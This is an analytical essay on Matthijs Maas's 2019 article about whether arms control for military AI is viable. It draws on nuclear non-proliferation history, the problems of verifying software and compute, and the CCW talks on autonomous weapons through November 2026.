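# Matthijs Maas on arms control for military AI: three lessons from nuclear weapons

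## The article's question and the dispute over its nuclear parallel

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas asks whether states could agree to limit the military use of artificial intelligence (AI), and what the history of nuclear weapons suggests about their chances. The article appeared in the journal *Contemporary Security Policy* when many observers expected an AI "arms race" and governments were already discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Maas was then a PhD fellow at the University of Copenhagen's law faculty and an affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford. He is now a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI and still studies arms control for military AI, among other subjects.

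Arms control means agreements or shared rules by which states limit the development, possession or use of weapons. These can keep a technology from spreading, ban a weapon, cap its numbers, or only restrict its use in war. Military AI covers any military use of AI, from software that predicts when a truck will need repair to weapons that choose targets. Autonomous weapons are a much narrower category. Once activated, they select and attack targets without further human action. Maas's title covers all military AI, while the Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons.

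Maas draws three lessons from the nuclear case. First, states can slow the spread of a weapon through norm institutionalization, which means writing a standard of conduct into treaties, laws and organisations. Second, epistemic communities can set arms control in motion if they organise. These are networks of recognised experts who share beliefs about a problem and press governments to adopt a common policy. Third, many military AI systems will stay prone to "normal accidents", Charles Perrow's term for failures that arise from a system's complexity and the tight coupling of its parts. Maas therefore describes assurances of "meaningful human control" as "largely inadequate". Such control requires people to keep informed and effective authority over a weapon's use of force.

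### From two lessons to three

In the article's acknowledgements, Maas thanks the participants of a 2016 conference on catastrophic risk in Cambridge, so the argument seems to have taken about three years to develop. He published a first version, *Two Lessons from Nuclear Arms Control for the Responsible Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2018), after a conference in Vienna that February. In it he disputed two assumptions that he found implicit in much of the debate. The first was that AI arms races are inevitable. He answered that states have at times slowed, channelled or even averted horizontal proliferation, the spread of a weapon to more states. The second was that states ignore calls for governance that conflict with their perceived interests. He answered that small communities of experts can prompt arms control and so curb vertical proliferation, the growth in the number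 or quality of weapons that states already hold.

Both assumptions are sweeping, so one good counterexample is enough to defeat them. This gives the nuclear case much of its force. If rival states accepted limits on the most powerful weapon they had, then strategic value alone does not rule limits out. But an example of restraint shows only that restraint is possible, not how likely it is with a different technology.

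The third lesson comes from a separate paper, *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), which Maas had presented earlier that month at a conference in New Orleans and which dealt with AI across society, from stock markets to hospitals. He argued that many AI applications may be even more susceptible to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation, and that the problem is probably worst in military use, where speed brings an advantage and rivals push each other to deploy early. The 2019 article adds this warning to the two hopeful lessons from Vienna. It fits imperfectly with them, because norms and experts are means of bringing limits about, whereas the accident argument concerns what one popular kind of limit would achieve once states had adopted it.

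In the accident paper, Maas conceded that AI is "a profoundly different technology" from nuclear weapons, but he saw a likeness in how the two operate, in the way that sensors, machines and human operators combine and fail. Hatz (2025) gives a wider justification in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a survey of the scholarship. It cites page 288 of the 2019 article among works that base the comparison on shared features: both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and matter greatly to the balance of power.

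Maas also grants large differences between AI and nuclear weapons. According to Hatz, he holds (pp. 286–287) that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, but that there could be an arms race in its military applications. He also acknowledges (pp. 289–290) that AI is hard to monitor and verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds three contrasts from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison: governments built the bomb, while private companies drive AI; nuclear weapons need heavy physical infrastructure, while AI is digital; and nuclear technology evolved over decades, while AI can advance during a single negotiation. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, keep the nuclear comparison anyway. Their best reason is that no other field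 has so long a record of hostile superpowers building agreements that each could check. They also say that AI researchers already know the concepts of deterrence, which is a reason to use the analogy in teaching but not evidence that its lessons apply to AI.

### Can states limit a general-purpose technology?

Maas's answer is a qualified yes. He speaks of efforts to "prevent, channel, or contain" the militarization of AI, so a slower spread or a less dangerous form of competition would count as success. The nuclear record is encouraging by that standard, since many states that could have built the bomb did not. Norms and expert networks can also start to have an effect before there is a working inspection system, which helps his case.

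In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) start from a much wider set of cases, from ancient prohibitions on poison to cluster munitions, and reach a more selective conclusion. They argue that states must want a limit, which depends on how they weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horror. The limit must also be feasible. The rule has to be clear, states must be able to obey it and see whether others do, and few states' consent should be essential.

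AI as a whole does badly on nearly all of these points. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Any officer could understand a rule of "no gas", but "no AI" would be like a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Nobody could say exactly what it prohibited, and many countries would have to keep it.

The industrial comparison also suggests narrow rules for specific uses of AI. States of that era regulated poison gas, expanding bullets, submarines and aircraft, but never tried to stop the spread of chemistry or engines. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the argument by Lamberth and Scharre, describes how some of these rules broke down for reasons other than civilian use of the underlying technology. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking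 a merchant ship, which left the submarine exposed to even a lightly armed ship. The prewar ban on gas covered only projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. The ban on blinding lasers has held better, and it avoids technical detail by forbidding weapons designed to blind, whatever their power. Lamberth and Scharre name nuclear stability, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity as areas to examine for AI rules.

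Their history also poses a problem for Maas. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet most of the world has renounced chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to the military and political value of nuclear weapons, and conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. If generals come to see AI as decisive, the nuclear precedent suggests that limits on numbers and spread are much more likely than renunciation.

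The most hostile view comes from Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a July 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute. They call the whole project a category error. Classic arms control counts objects and caps their number. An AI model offers nothing comparable to count, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that an inspector could find in an inventory. What states really compete over is industrial capacity: chips, factories, engineers and electricity. (The authors disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas that came up in conversation with one of them.)

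Dodge and Hochberg also argue on political grounds that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure China did not comply. They cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. They add that China trails in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so a general slowdown would help it catch up. They want Washington and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and expertise, and to move as fast as possible themselves.

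The counting objection is strong against a treaty on "AI" and much weaker against a treaty on some physical thing that AI makes more dangerous. Scharre and Lamberth would readily concede the first point. The evidence on cheating is mixed. They cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always drew violations by the other. A state that cheats can therefore usually expect the other side to cheat too, which gives it a reason to comply. But in the same passage they note that democratic institutions can make a state more likely to keep complying after an opponent has broken the rules, which is close to the asymmetry that worries Dodge and Hochberg.

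To show that nobody could enforce a treaty, they describe how badly the present chip controls leak, but those leaks also weaken their own remedy, an export embargo. They cite Singapore's decision to charge three men in February 2025 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking such chips through cloud services. The embargo does have one real advantage in that it needs no cooperation from Beijing.

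*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, finds traditional arms control ill-suited to artificial general intelligence but proposes new governance models, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications.

### Checking compliance

Most of these disagreements are ultimately about verification, or how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Morrow's reciprocity deters cheating only if someone can detect it.

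Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the general difficulty in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare", and Lamberth and Scharre apply it to AI. A state will not accept limits unless it can see that its rival is keeping them. But inspections that would reveal cheating may also reveal the inspected state's weaknesses, which its rival could exploit in an arms race or a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection can catch cheating without revealing enough to endanger the inspected state.

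Physics sometimes helped nuclear negotiators find that level. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, with little disruption to the forces under inspection. Fujimoto and Benz know of no equivalent for AI. Researchers are trying to predict what a neural network will do from its internal structure, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

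The forbidden feature of an AI weapon is usually in its software. A "smart" missile can look exactly like a "dumb" one, so inspectors would have to examine the code, which owners are especially reluctant to show a rival. Even if the owner agreed, it could install different software across a whole fleet after the inspectors left, far faster than anyone could build new missiles. Lamberth and Scharre consider two possible solutions. Devices fixed to the weapons could alert inspectors to any change in the software, but a routine update on the eve of a conflict might then look like a violation and make the crisis worse. Alternatively, engineers could build the permitted code into the hardware, for instance in read-only memory. Lamberth and Scharre regard inspections as a weak option until something of this kind works.

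They suggest two ways to avoid having to inspect software. States could regulate what they can see, such as size, range or payload. Several Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile, including conventional ones, because nobody could easily check which carried nuclear warheads. A modern counterpart would ban all small armed drones, including remotely piloted ones, to prevent autonomous swarms. Alternatively, states could regulate behaviour, with rules for how an uncrewed warship acts near other vessels. Such rules would not cover what happens out of sight, above all the role of AI in nuclear command and control, and a software update can change behaviour overnight.

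The most developed reply to the sceptics is based on chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised processors, which are physical objects from a supply chain with few producers at its narrowest points. They might therefore serve the same role as enriched uranium and plutonium in nuclear safeguards. According to Hatz, Mauricio Baker argued in "Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties" (2023) that focusing on such hardware could reduce the verification problem to a level that states have already handled in the nuclear field, provided that governments and researchers develop the technical methods and institutions in advance.

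This approach has considerable limits. Hatz relays two from Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing power. Chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect than nuclear material, and anyone can copy a trained model once it is released, which has no nuclear parallel. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing power needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021, so a threshold fixed in a treaty would let through more capable systems each year. Running a finished model also takes far less computing power than training it. Once Meta's LLaMA model had leaked onto an internet forum, controls on chips could do little to stop its spread.

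Monitoring data centres could reveal a very large training run, but it would reveal almost nothing about whether a given drone picks its own targets, because the software for that can be small and run on ordinary hardware. Chip monitoring therefore suits an agreement on the most advanced general models better than one on autonomous weapons, the subject diplomats in Geneva have been discussing.

Not all arms control depends on formal verification, though. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent provide for no oversight. They read this as a sign of fragility. Scharre and Lamberth conclude from similar cases, such as the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 Geneva Gas Protocol, that states can manage without inspectors if they can observe each other in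 some other way. The 40 percent figure cannot settle which reading is right, because it does not show how many of the agreements without oversight held.

Wan and colleagues report a trend that is more troubling for anyone who hopes to copy the nuclear model. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian strategic warheads and expired in February 2026 without a successor. Verifying an agreement on AI would be hard even if governments still regularly negotiated verification.

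### How scholars have used the article

The University of Copenhagen's page for the article lists 58 Scopus citations. Horowitz (2026) cited it in the *Texas National Security Review* seven years after its publication.

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, wrote the fullest review of the literature around it. Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language works that combine AI with nuclear terms such as "nonproliferation" or "IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency), then checked their reference lists for more. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance, engage properly with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. Forty-three works qualified, including Maas's article.

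Critics of the analogy usually argue that the two technologies differ too much. Hatz replies that many of the 43 works use the comparison in ways that do not depend on likeness. They use the vocabulary of deterrence and stability to describe how competition over AI differs from the Cold War. They also use the comparison to identify plans to avoid. For example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, and one study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union refused because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance. The comparison also makes ambitious proposals more credible, because serious people once made similar proposals for atomic energy. On this view, a nuclear policy that would clearly fail for AI is still instructive if someone works out why it would fail.

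This is a fair defence of studying the nuclear record, but it gives less support to Maas's particular claims. A warning can be useful because the two cases differ. However, the claim that norms will slow the spread of AI weapons because they slowed the spread of nuclear ones holds only if the cases are alike in whatever made the norms work. The sample is also biased, because Hatz included only works by people who already thought nuclear history was worth learning from.

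Maas takes up AI governance more broadly in his later book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). According to Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, Maas argues that AI governance will have to fit into a patchwork of overlapping institutions. He also returns to epistemic communities as a bridge between technical knowledge and policy. Rayón-Viña objects that he does not explain in any detail who would pay for that work or oversee it.

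## Whether norms can hold states back from AI weapons

Maas bases the first lesson on the number of countries that could have built nuclear weapons and did not. He cites a February 1963 memorandum from Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, to President Kennedy, written when only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had the bomb. McNamara judged that eight more countries would probably be able to make one within ten years: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. He expected costs to fall and thought that unrestricted testing would speed the spread. A month later Kennedy told reporters he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975.

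Three of the eight built nuclear weapons. China tested a bomb in 1964 and India tested a device in 1974. Israel has never confirmed its arsenal but probably had a weapon by the late 1960s. The other five never built one. South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea, which were not among the eight, later did, and South Africa then dismantled its bombs. More than sixty years after the memorandum, nine states have nuclear weapons.

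Kennedy's fear did not come true. McNamara's estimate holds up better because it concerned the ability to build a bomb, and West Germany and Japan could almost certainly have built one by 1973 if they had tried. US intelligence analysts also considered motives in *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, which aimed to estimate the "capabilities and intentions" of possible new nuclear states. Benoît Pelopidas, whom Maas also cites, objects that proliferation experts have long assumed that states want the bomb, which makes every state without one look like a policy success. If a country never much wanted the bomb, the fact that it has none is not evidence that a norm held it back.

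### Why states forgo the bomb

In his November 1964 memorandum *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* (Rostow, 1964), Walt Rostow, then head of policy planning at the US State Department, complained that American thinking swung between sweeping arms control measures and occasional pressure on a single government. He urged officials to find out what shaped each government's decision about nuclear weapons and to act on that.

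The political scientist Scott Sagan later sorted the possible motives into three models in "Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?" (1996). In the security model, a state builds the bomb to meet a military threat, above all from a nuclear-armed rival, and abstains if there is no such threat or an ally protects it. In the domestic politics model, the decision depends on whether scientists, officers or politicians stand to gain from a weapons programme. In the norms model, a weapon is a symbol, which a government may want as a mark of a modern great power or reject as something respectable states do not have.

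Ukraine shows how hard it is to tell the models apart. It inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and by 1996 it had sent them all to Russia. The security model seems to predict the opposite, since Ukraine was already in dispute over Crimea with a large, nuclear-armed neighbour. The model's defenders reply that Moscow still controlled the launch codes. Kyiv would have needed years to turn the warheads into a usable deterrent, while facing Russian and Western hostility. In exchange for the warheads, Ukraine received fuel for its reactors, American money and, in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, assurances about its borders.

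Domestic politics also favored disarmament. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, the economy was collapsing, and the Soviet warhead laboratories were in Russia, so Ukraine had no comparable lobby of bomb designers. In support of the norms model, Sagan points out that by the early 1990s people associated new nuclear weapons with the governments of Iraq and North Korea, whereas a new nuclear state in 1960 would have joined France. Ukraine had also promised to stay non-nuclear in its 1990 declaration of sovereignty, when it was seeking recognition as an independent country.

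All three accounts fit Ukraine's decision to give up its nuclear weapons, so the case does not prove that the norm was decisive. The norm probably made the other inducements work better, because Ukrainian leaders could learn from it what the West would reward. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and full invasion in 2022 have since made the case a poor argument for restraint.

On the security model, a government will field autonomous weapons if a rival has them or soon will, and the pressure to do so may be stronger than it was with nuclear weapons. Armies at war use drones every day, and a drone that picks its own targets keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. An ally's protection is also a weaker substitute for having the weapons. An American nuclear guarantee meant Japan did not need its own bomb, but a threat of retaliation does not stop a swarm of cheap drones at the front.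 On the domestic model, much depends on whether drone makers and the units that use drones have more influence than officers who distrust a weapon they cannot recall. On the norms model, what the weapons symbolize is still unsettled, because they can stand for a modern army or for machines that kill people without anyone deciding to. Campaigners for a treaty have more influence over this motive than over the other two.

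### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty changed

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the main example of an institutionalized norm in the nuclear field. It opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear material. In return they gain access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Almost every country has joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

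Maas cites two studies that try to measure what the treaty achieved. In "The Little Known Story of De-proliferation" (2010), Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt examined every state that had ever engaged in nuclear weapons activities, from early research to finished bombs, and found that most had stopped. After the treaty, fewer states started and more gave up. Müller and Schmidt considered other explanations, including alliances and the spread of democracy, and concluded that the norm against proliferation accounted for much of the change. Their broad definition of nuclear weapons activities raises the number of reversals, because it counts states that dropped some exploratory research as well as those that gave up serious programmes.

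States may also have joined the treaty because they had already decided against the bomb, and a pattern over time cannot rule this out. In "Do Arms Control Treaties Work?" (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated how willing each state was to take on such commitments in the first place, and adjusted for this when they compared members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is the better evidence that the treaty itself changed behaviour, although no statistical adjustment can capture everything a government privately intends.

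Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke's "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation" (2007), an earlier study on Maas's reference list, is less encouraging. Jo and Gartzke also found that NPT members were less likely to start a weapons programme, but they did not find that the treaty had deterred proliferation across the international system. They found that security concerns and technical capability were important influences on whether a state started a programme.

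None of these studies isolates the effect of the norm. A non-nuclear state that joins the NPT promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, accepts inspections and gets access to civilian nuclear technology in return, and the studies measure the combined effect. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably lack both the inspections and the reward. Nobody has a workable way to inspect the software, and governments could hardly offer civilian AI as a reward when companies already sell it widely.

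### Rival explanations of the restraint

Alliances account for some of the restraint. Four of the five countries on McNamara's list that never built a bomb (Canada, Italy, Japan and West Germany) were under American protection. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons work in the 1970s after Washington put pressure on them, so their restraint looks more like dependence than conviction. Sweden is the best counterexample. It had no formal ally and had done serious research on a bomb, yet it signed the NPT in 1968 and wound the work down. Maria Rost Rublee, in *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), used Sweden as one of her cases to argue that the growing norm changed how governments judged their own interests. But Swedish leaders could also hope for American help in a war with the Soviet Union.

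Norms and alliances can also work together. The NPT gave Washington a general rule to invoke against its allies, so its demands on Seoul or Taipei rested on more than its own preference. This argument hardly applies to military AI at present, because Washington opposes the binding rule it would have to invoke.

Cost and technical difficulty are a more serious problem for the parallel. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are expensive and hard to hide, so other governments have years to notice and object. Cost does not explain why rich industrial countries such as Japan and Sweden abstained, which supports Maas's argument for countries like them. But poorer states, and armed groups that sign no treaties, may have abstained mainly because they could not make nuclear weapons, and many of them could obtain small autonomous drones.

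The NPT is also unequal, and India has long condemned it for letting five states keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to others. An AI treaty on the same pattern would let the leading military powers keep their autonomous weapons and stop everyone else from catching up. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of how governments and experts discuss both technologies, finds that debate increasingly favours risk management and non-proliferation over disarmament or preventive bans. Even so, nearly every state joined the NPT, and its members agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely. Most of them were safer if their neighbours had no bomb, whatever the five did. An AI treaty could offer a similar benefit, but it would be hard to draw the same line between states. A nuclear test on a known date showed which states belonged to the privileged group, whereas no single event marks the change when a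 drone's software gradually takes over more of the pilot's work.

Nuclear arms control has also weakened recently. New START capped the strategic warheads that the United States and Russia could deploy at 1,550 each and gave each side the right to inspect the other. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (Messmer 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, says Russia did so because it no longer wanted American inspectors at its sites. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the numerical limits, but without inspections or exchanges of data. The United States had not responded when the treaty expired in February 2026, and the two countries now have no agreed limits on strategic weapons for the first time in more than fifty years. China's arsenal, which no treaty limits, roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025.

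This is vertical proliferation, the growth of existing arsenals, whereas the first lesson rests mainly on horizontal proliferation, the spread of weapons to new states. No new state has acquired the bomb since New START lapsed, and the NPT remains in force. But the two kinds of proliferation may be connected. In 1965 the US Committee on Nuclear Proliferation told President Johnson that other countries were unlikely to abstain "indefinitely" if the superpowers continued their arms race. The superpowers' arsenals grew for another two decades while most of the likely candidates did not acquire the bomb, so the connection seems weak. Messmer nevertheless reports that many NPT members are dissatisfied with the retreat from disarmament, and recommends that the five nuclear powers begin with a minimum statement of support for the treaty.

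The end of New START also shows that a detailed rule with inspections, built up over decades, lasts only while both governments want it. Those governments, the United States and Russia, now have a veto over rules for autonomous weapons.

### Building a norm for autonomous weapons

A norm entrepreneur is a person, group or state that campaigns for a new standard of conduct. In a well-known model by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, entrepreneurs first define the problem and win early supporters. Once enough states have joined, others follow quickly in a "cascade", and eventually governments take the standard for granted. Tim Sweijs and Sofia Romansky apply the model to military AI in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024), published by the Canadian think tank CIGI. They argue that a norm spreads more easily if important states can accept it, others can check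 compliance, and someone can enforce it. They also warn of "norm signalling", in which a state endorses a standard for its reputation and carries on as before.

Eoin McNamara is more hopeful in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024). He argues that the process behind the nuclear taboos could also stigmatize unethical uses of AI, and that the great powers could start with reciprocal steps to reduce risk. But people have to recognise an offence before they can stigmatize it. That is easy with a nuclear explosion, but the survivors of a drone strike may never learn whether a person or a program chose the target.

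States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. In 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles, which affirm that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. This was a small step, because the principles forbid nothing that was not already illegal. A review conference in 2021 failed to start treaty negotiations. In 2023 the CCW's members told their expert group to draft the elements of an "instrument" by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding.

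Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and a year later it adopted a second by 166 to 3. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for another in committee (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). These votes show that concern is almost universal, but the resolutions are not binding, and a vote for more talks commits a government to very little.

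The United States promoted a different kind of norm with its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in February 2023. The declaration covers military AI in general and is not legally binding. Governments that endorse it pledge to review new weapons for legality, test their systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than fifty governments have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that point before other states formally endorsed the text in November 2023.

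The declaration came out at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea hosted in The Hague. About sixty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's general call to action. A similar number backed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, this time without China. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, and the United States and China were not among them. According to the CIGI paper, the main criticism of the Hague call to action and the American declaration is that neither defined "responsible" AI. The summits lost some of their broad early support as their texts became more specific.

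### The decision of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what should follow the expert group's work. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed treaty negotiations. Midway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules, about half the UN's members, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

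Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a cascade rarely begins before about a third of all states have accepted a norm, so on numbers alone the norm against autonomous weapons should be well on its way to one. But they add that a norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain states, which for autonomous weapons are the countries that make them. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), and the CCW acts only by consensus of its 128 parties.

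Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened on the last night. He works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and is openly critical of both powers. By Thursday evening the draft listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the proposed protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the text still included negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

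The parties therefore agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without deciding its content or legal force. Russia had been more obstructive than the United States. It blocked the agenda on the first day, and its procedural objections forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. It has argued for years that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The United States also opposed binding rules and, according to Løvold, worked to weaken the text. This is consistent with its preference for voluntary standards like those in its 2023 declaration. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), both countries want more freedom to develop such weapons.

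The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament, while Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". The decision keeps every major power in the talks and commits them to produce an outcome by a deadline, but it also lets any one of them prevent that outcome from becoming law.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a less encouraging precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons than it first appears. In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the NPT was ready seven years later. But the United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the treaty, because it restrained other countries and let the two powers keep their own arsenals. A ban on autonomous weapons would restrain the United States and Russia first. It would resemble the 2017 treaty prohibiting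 nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power has joined, though many other states have.

Some campaigners now want willing states to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The major military powers stayed out of both treaties. Such a treaty could still make using the weapons more politically damaging and influence what members buy. It would do less to change how a state judges its security needs when its enemy has not joined.

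Military programmes are on a faster schedule. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the American armed forces' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a memorandum dated nine days after the Geneva decision. It sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, before the diplomats are due to finish. The new command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memorandum, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if legislation does not pass.

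The new command's approved mission covers "unmanned" capabilities, which include drones that people fly by remote control, so its creation does not by itself mean that the United States will field weapons that choose their own targets. A ban on autonomous attack would leave much of the command's work untouched. Activists cited by ABC News say that armies have already deployed armed drones that can strike targets independently in a few conflict zones, but not widely. A norm could therefore still form before such weapons become common.

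Sagan's domestic model suggests that the opportunity for restraint will shrink as organisations grow up around the technology. The Pentagon memorandum calls for new career fields in robotics. Each American service will set up its own component of the Autonomous Warfare Command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*), and the Army is also creating a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). Officers whose promotions depend on these systems will have reason to resist limits on them. Most countries that gave up the bomb did so before building any forces around it.

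## Whether expert communities can bring about arms control

Maas's second lesson is that experts who want limits on military AI can influence governments, provided they organise. When a government thinks a limit is against its interests, these experts have to change its view of those interests. Officers and companies with a stake in autonomous weapons can also call on plenty of technical expertise.

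### How experts gain influence

Peter Haas (1992) explained how this might happen in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. He defined an epistemic community as a group of people with recognised expertise in a field who can speak with authority on the policy questions it raises. The members must also share values that give them a reason to act, agree on what causes the problem and therefore which policies would help, use the same tests to decide whether a claim is valid, and work towards a common policy that they believe will make people better off.

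Most groups that try to influence governments fail at least one of these conditions. Economists share methods but no single political aim, though a school such as the Keynesians might qualify. Members of an interest group share an aim but need not agree on causes. Haas expects members of an epistemic community, unlike those of an interest group, to withdraw from the debate if the evidence turns against their causal beliefs. In disputes over whaling, for example, he separates whale biologists from both the industry's managers and the environmental lobby. Experts can still qualify if they are wrong, because he wants to explain their influence.

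Experts' influence depends on officials' uncertainty. Officials tend to rely on habit until a crisis or a failed policy shows them that they cannot predict the results of their choices. They then turn to specialists, who can explain cause and effect, help the government identify its interests, and draft policies. The experts' influence lasts longer if they get posts in ministries and international bodies, and it can spread abroad when their government persuades others.

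Haas is cautious about how much influence expert communities have. Earlier studies of science advice had found only slight and passing effects. When the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics usually decides the matter. Leaders may also consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to spread the blame if it fails. And experts can agree that cooperation is pointless. Attempts to coordinate policy on international commodities collapsed after new research suggested that there were no joint gains.

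### From seminar rooms to the ABM Treaty

Emanuel Adler applied this account to nuclear weapons in "The Emergence of Cooperation", an article in the same issue. No leader had experienced a war between nuclear powers, so their expectations of one came from theories and models. Adler argues that a community of American experts supplied those theories and American leaders adopted them. He argues that the theories then spread to the Soviet Union and shaped the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

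The community formed in the late 1950s and included physicists with experience of weapons research, academics at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and strategists from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Their main idea was that vulnerable weapons are dangerous. If each side could destroy the other's bombers and missiles by striking first, both would be tempted to do so in a crisis. Neither would gain by starting a war if both could retaliate after any attack. Enemies therefore shared an interest in protecting each other's deterrent.

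Limits on missile defences could make both sides safer. A state with good defences around its cities might think it could survive a nuclear war, and its rival would build more missiles to get through them. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the general approach to arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), after a summer of study groups in Massachusetts. They treated arms control as military cooperation between enemies, which need not mean fewer weapons.

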